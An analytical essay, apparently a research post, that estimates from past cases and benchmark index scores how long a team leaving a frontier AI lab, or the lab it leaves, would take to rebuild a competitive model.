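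A lab could also test the question directly by giving its models, code and a fixed amount of compute to good researchers who had never worked there, forbidding them to talk to the usual team, and comparing the two groups' progress after a month or two. If the newcomers did nearly as well, the lab would have little to fear from a walkout. Outsiders can't run this test on their own, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, so they might be able to run the test there.

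## How long would a rebuild take?

There have been too few cases for statistics, but enough for a rough estimate. A departed team has to get money and compute, rebuild its training stack and data, run the main training, and post-train the result. The total time depends a good deal on which of these steps it can do at the same time.

### The stages, and which can overlap

Well-known founders need only a few months to raise money. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised its first $1 billion three months after its founding, and Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion after five. Getting chips takes longer. Thinking Machines will have waited about two years by the time its gigawatt of computing capacity starts to come online. A team that joins a large company avoids nearly all of these delays, though contracts and visas could still take a month or two.

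A team without its old code and data also has to replace them. Patel and Nishball guessed that OpenAI's staff would lose four to six months at Microsoft in this situation, and most of that estimate was for replacing the code and data. Meta's new team took nine months to rebuild its stack, train Muse Spark and post-train it, so the stack alone probably took about six.

The length of the main training run is the total computation it needs divided by the combined speed of the chips. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many labs used in 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 100,000 of them, the run takes 6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, which is 19 days. With 10,000, it takes more than six months. So a team that is short of chips loses time both waiting for them and training more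 slowly. Today's best models probably need more computation than GPT-5 did, but newer chips are also faster.

Post-training and testing can take a cautious lab a long time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. Labs that now release a model every few months can't spend that long, so two to four months seems more typical.

Some of this work can overlap. Engineers can write software and filter text while the founders negotiate for chips, and researchers can practise post-training on open-weight models before they have a model of their own. But the main run can't start until the chips, code and data are all ready, and the last round of post-training needs the model that run produces. The time to a first serious model is therefore the time it takes to get the chips or to prepare the code and data, whichever is longer, plus the time for the main run and the final post-training.

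### The cases on one scale

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. In the table below, a rebuild is complete when the company has a model within three points of the best public model at the time, which is about the index's margin of error. Time is measured from the company's founding or, for people who joined a bigger company, from that company's announcement of the move. The table uses scores up to August 2026.

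| Team | Clock starts | Months to first large model | Points behind the best at that release | Months to within three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2021 | 26 (Claude) | Not scored | 37 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| xAI | March 2023 | 8 (Grok-1) | Not scored | 28 (Grok 4) |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 10 (Mistral Large) | 5 | 15 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection's team at Microsoft | March 2024 | 17 (MAI-1-preview) | Not scored | Unknown |
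| Reflection AI | March 2024 | 31 (Beam 1.0) | Not scored | Unknown |
| SSI | June 2024 | None after 28 | – | – |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 17 (Inkling) | 14 | Not after 18 |
| Meta's new team | June 2025 | 9 (Muse Spark) | 6 | Not after 13 |
| DeepSeek, for comparison | July 2023 | 4 (a 67-billion-weight model) | Not scored | 18 (R1) |

The threshold for a completed rebuild is somewhat arbitrary. DeepSeek-V2 missed it by 0.02 points in May 2024, and if it had scored slightly higher, DeepSeek's time would be 10 months instead of 18. The times also depend on the choice of index. Artificial Analysis found Meta level with OpenAI in September 2026, after 14 months, with a model released too late to be included in the scores used here.

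Anthropic and Mistral also had an easier target because the frontier was moving more slowly. Epoch AI finds that it rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and has risen by about 14 a year since. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5, almost the same as the 126.2 of the GPT-4 from a year earlier.

A lab that catches up once can fall behind again. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, reached a score that OpenAI had passed 16 months earlier.

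### How far behind are labs without defectors?

DeepSeek got within three points in 18 months without hiring OpenAI's researchers, though it grew out of a hedge fund that already owned a lot of chips. People who leave frontier labs should therefore get credit only for doing better than companies like DeepSeek.

For established labs, lag is usually measured by how many months earlier the world's best model reached the same score. Open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chinese models, open or not, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

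Other estimates are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 came close to GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was just over four months behind the American leaders when it came out, according to index scores from the summer of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was five months behind, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was six. So a well-run lab with no defectors from the American leaders can expect to be about four to seven months behind them.

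Meta, with more than fifty expensive hires, was in the same range. Its Muse Spark model was a little under five months behind the frontier when released in April, and Muse Spark 1.2 was six months behind in August. Thinking Machines did worse, with Inkling 11 months behind. The smaller Inkling-Small, which scored slightly higher, was nine months behind. On this evidence, know-how from OpenAI didn't get either company closer to the frontier than Moonshot got without it.

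That is a little unfair to the newcomers, who were just starting, while Moonshot had been training models for three years. Defectors seem to help a company reach the followers' position faster, but it is much less clear that they help it get past that position. Anthropic did get past it, and so did xAI for a while in 2025, with one of the world's largest clusters.

Followers may also be further behind than a general index suggests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%. The best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic scored 10.9%, and it came from Google, which has plenty of chips, money and researchers.

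### Three situations for the leavers

The next table gives a range in months for each stage. The ranges are judgments based on the cases, and they assume a group large enough to cover all the main jobs. In each column, the fifth row is the larger of the first two numbers plus the third and fourth.

| | Host with compute and a licence to the old weights and code | Host with compute but no licence | New company |
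|---|---|---|---|
| Money, contracts and compute | 1–2 | 1–2 | 6–18 |
| Training stack and data | 0–1 | 4–8 | 6–12 |
| Main training run | 0–2 | 1–3 | 2–6 |
| Final post-training and testing | 2–4 | 2–4 | 3–6 |
| First serious model | 3–8 | 7–15 | 11–30 |
| Level with the frontier | 3–10 | 12–24 | 24–48, if ever |

The stages are unlikely to all go as well as possible, or all as badly as possible, so the middle of each total range is more likely than its ends. Meta took nine months, which fits the column for a host without a licence, and Thinking Machines took 17, which is near the middle of the column for a new company. Mistral and xAI were faster than the range in that column, but they were training models at 2023 scale. Coding agents have probably made the stack quicker to rebuild since then, which favours the lower numbers in the stack row.

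In the licensed case, the main run can add no time to the rebuild because the team could improve its old model before training a new one. These improvements can be large. DeepSeek raised V3's score from 133 to 137 in three months without changing the underlying pretrained model.

Inflection's former staff don't fit the licensed column well. They had Microsoft's chips and a licence to their old models, yet took 17 months to show a large model. A licence and a lot of chips evidently don't guarantee a fast rebuild, although Inflection's old models had never been at the frontier and its former staff were probably under less pressure than OpenAI's staff would have been.

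The last row needs another step because a first model usually trails the best. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so three points equal about 2.6 months of progress. Muse Spark was 4.6 months behind, so Meta still had to make up two months to come within three points. Meta gained 19.5 points in the year between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, about 1.4 times the frontier's pace, and xAI improved at a similar rate between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A team that keeps up this pace gains 0.4 months on the frontier every month, so Meta would have needed another five months, or 14 in all. This happens to match the Artificial Analysis figure, but a slightly different pace would have changed the estimate by several months.

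The same calculation gives a much later date for Thinking Machines. Its better-scoring model was 9.2 months behind, so it has 6.6 months to make up.

- At 1.4 times the frontier's pace, this takes another 16 or 17 months, and the company draws level about 34 months after its founding.
- At 1.2 times, it takes 33 more months, or 50 in all.
- At the frontier's own pace, it never happens.

FutureSearch's central forecast for the company is January 2032, which implies a pace of about 1.1. The faster pace may not hold for several years, because part of Meta's big gain came from its one-off move to reasoning models.

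A team with a licence hardly has this problem if its old lab was at the frontier. A delay of one or two months puts it less than three points behind, so its first new model would probably count as level.

Three of the six start-ups in the table of cases have so far come within three points of the best model, and only Anthropic is at the top today. A company founded now seems to have about a one in four chance of matching the best model within four years. The chance could be somewhat higher for a team that secures a very large cluster in its first year.

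### How long for the company they left?

The remaining company still has its model, chips, code and data, but too few people. How long its progress stalls depends mostly on how many leave. When leaders go and most of the engineers stay, the stall seems to last zero to six months. OpenAI showed no visible gap in its progress after its departures in 2024.

xAI did show one, at least on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4.20 was three months behind the best model in February 2026, while the founders were leaving. Grok 4.3 was eight months behind in April, just after the last of them had gone, and Grok 4.6 was six months behind in August. So the company was about three months worse off than before the departures, although Artificial Analysis was kinder to Grok 4.6. The April model was also fairly small, which may explain part of the drop.

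After a nearly total exit, the company would have to go through these steps:

- Hiring a core team would take three to nine months. Meta hired fifty people in about two, but under much better conditions.
- Learning the old training stack, or replacing it, would take another three to nine months.
- The main run would take one to three months, since the chips are already there.
- Final post-training and testing would take two to four months.

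This adds up to 9 to 25 months before a new model. The first arrivals could start on the code while the company is still hiring, so about 15 months is a reasonable central guess. The company could use everything other labs had published in the meantime, so it wouldn't have to start from where its old model stopped. The new model might come out four to seven months behind the frontier, as other followers' models do. If the company then improved at 1.4 times the frontier's pace, it would need another four to eleven months to get within three points of the frontier, or about two years in total.

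Those two years assume that good researchers want the jobs. If they don't, the company could end up like Inflection, which stopped trying.

A team that joined a company that already has compute would probably need less than two years to rebuild, even without a licence, while most new companies would need more. The strength of a board's position therefore depends a good deal on whether a company like Microsoft is ready to take the staff.

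### What a delay costs in capability

A delay can also be expressed in points. At 14 points a year, a lab that makes no progress for four months falls 14 × 4 ÷ 12 = 4.7 points behind where it would have been. A six-month delay puts it 7 points behind, and a fourteen-month delay about 16. For comparison, GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out four months after GPT-5, is five points above it, and GPT-6 Astra, which Lee put at 166, is sixteen points above GPT-5.

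Progress may now be faster than that. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from a record of 162.5 in June. That is a rise of 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 a year. But the newsletter also listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than Lee had reported in September, so some of the rise probably comes from a revision of the scale. Without those three points, the rate is about 20 a year.

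| Standstill | 14 points a year | 20 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 months | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 14 months | 16 | 23 | 33 |

One release is weak evidence of a new trend. Epoch AI's earlier trend projects to 168 by mid-November, with a 90% range for a new record model that reaches up to 174, so Fable 5.2 is right at the top of the range expected under the old rate. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled points towards the faster rates, as does the rise in the top GDPx score from 12% to 19.3% within November.

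If the frontier has sped up, catching up is harder as well as more expensive. Meta improved by 19.5 points a year, which was enough to narrow the gap while the frontier rose by 14. If the frontier had risen by 20 points a year, Meta would have gained nothing, and at 28 it would have fallen further behind.

A frozen lab can also limit its losses by serving another developer's model. The best open-weight models have been about 8 points behind the frontier in 2026. A company whose own model had fallen 16 points behind could switch to one, as Character.AI did, and close half the gap.

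Index points are also an imperfect guide to what customers would notice. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. For some jobs, a model 7 points behind the leader may be just as useful, or just as inadequate.

### Reasons to distrust the ranges

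All of these numbers come from nine cases, several of which contribute only a single date. The scores also change. Epoch AI's score for Muse Spark fell from 155.1 in the spring to 152.6 by September, a drop nearly as large as the three-point cut-off.

The table leaves out most failed labs, because a group that left a big lab, ran out of money and never released a model has no score and often no press coverage. This makes start-ups look more successful than they are, so the range for a new company is probably too short and the one in four chance may be too generous.

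Anthropic, xAI and Meta all had a rapidly growing supply of chips while they were catching up, so nobody can say how much of their speed came from the people. A team whose chip supply stayed flat would take longer.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no frontier lab has ever lost its whole staff. The teams in the table started with a few people to a few dozen, and each had to find specialists it lacked. Several hundred colleagues leaving together would already include nearly all of those specialists, so they might rebuild faster than any team has so far, if somebody could pay them and give them chips. There is no comparable case for the company they left. The range of 9 to 25 months for that company comes from companies that kept most of their engineers or chose to stop competing, and the true figure after a walkout of 97% could easily be outside it.
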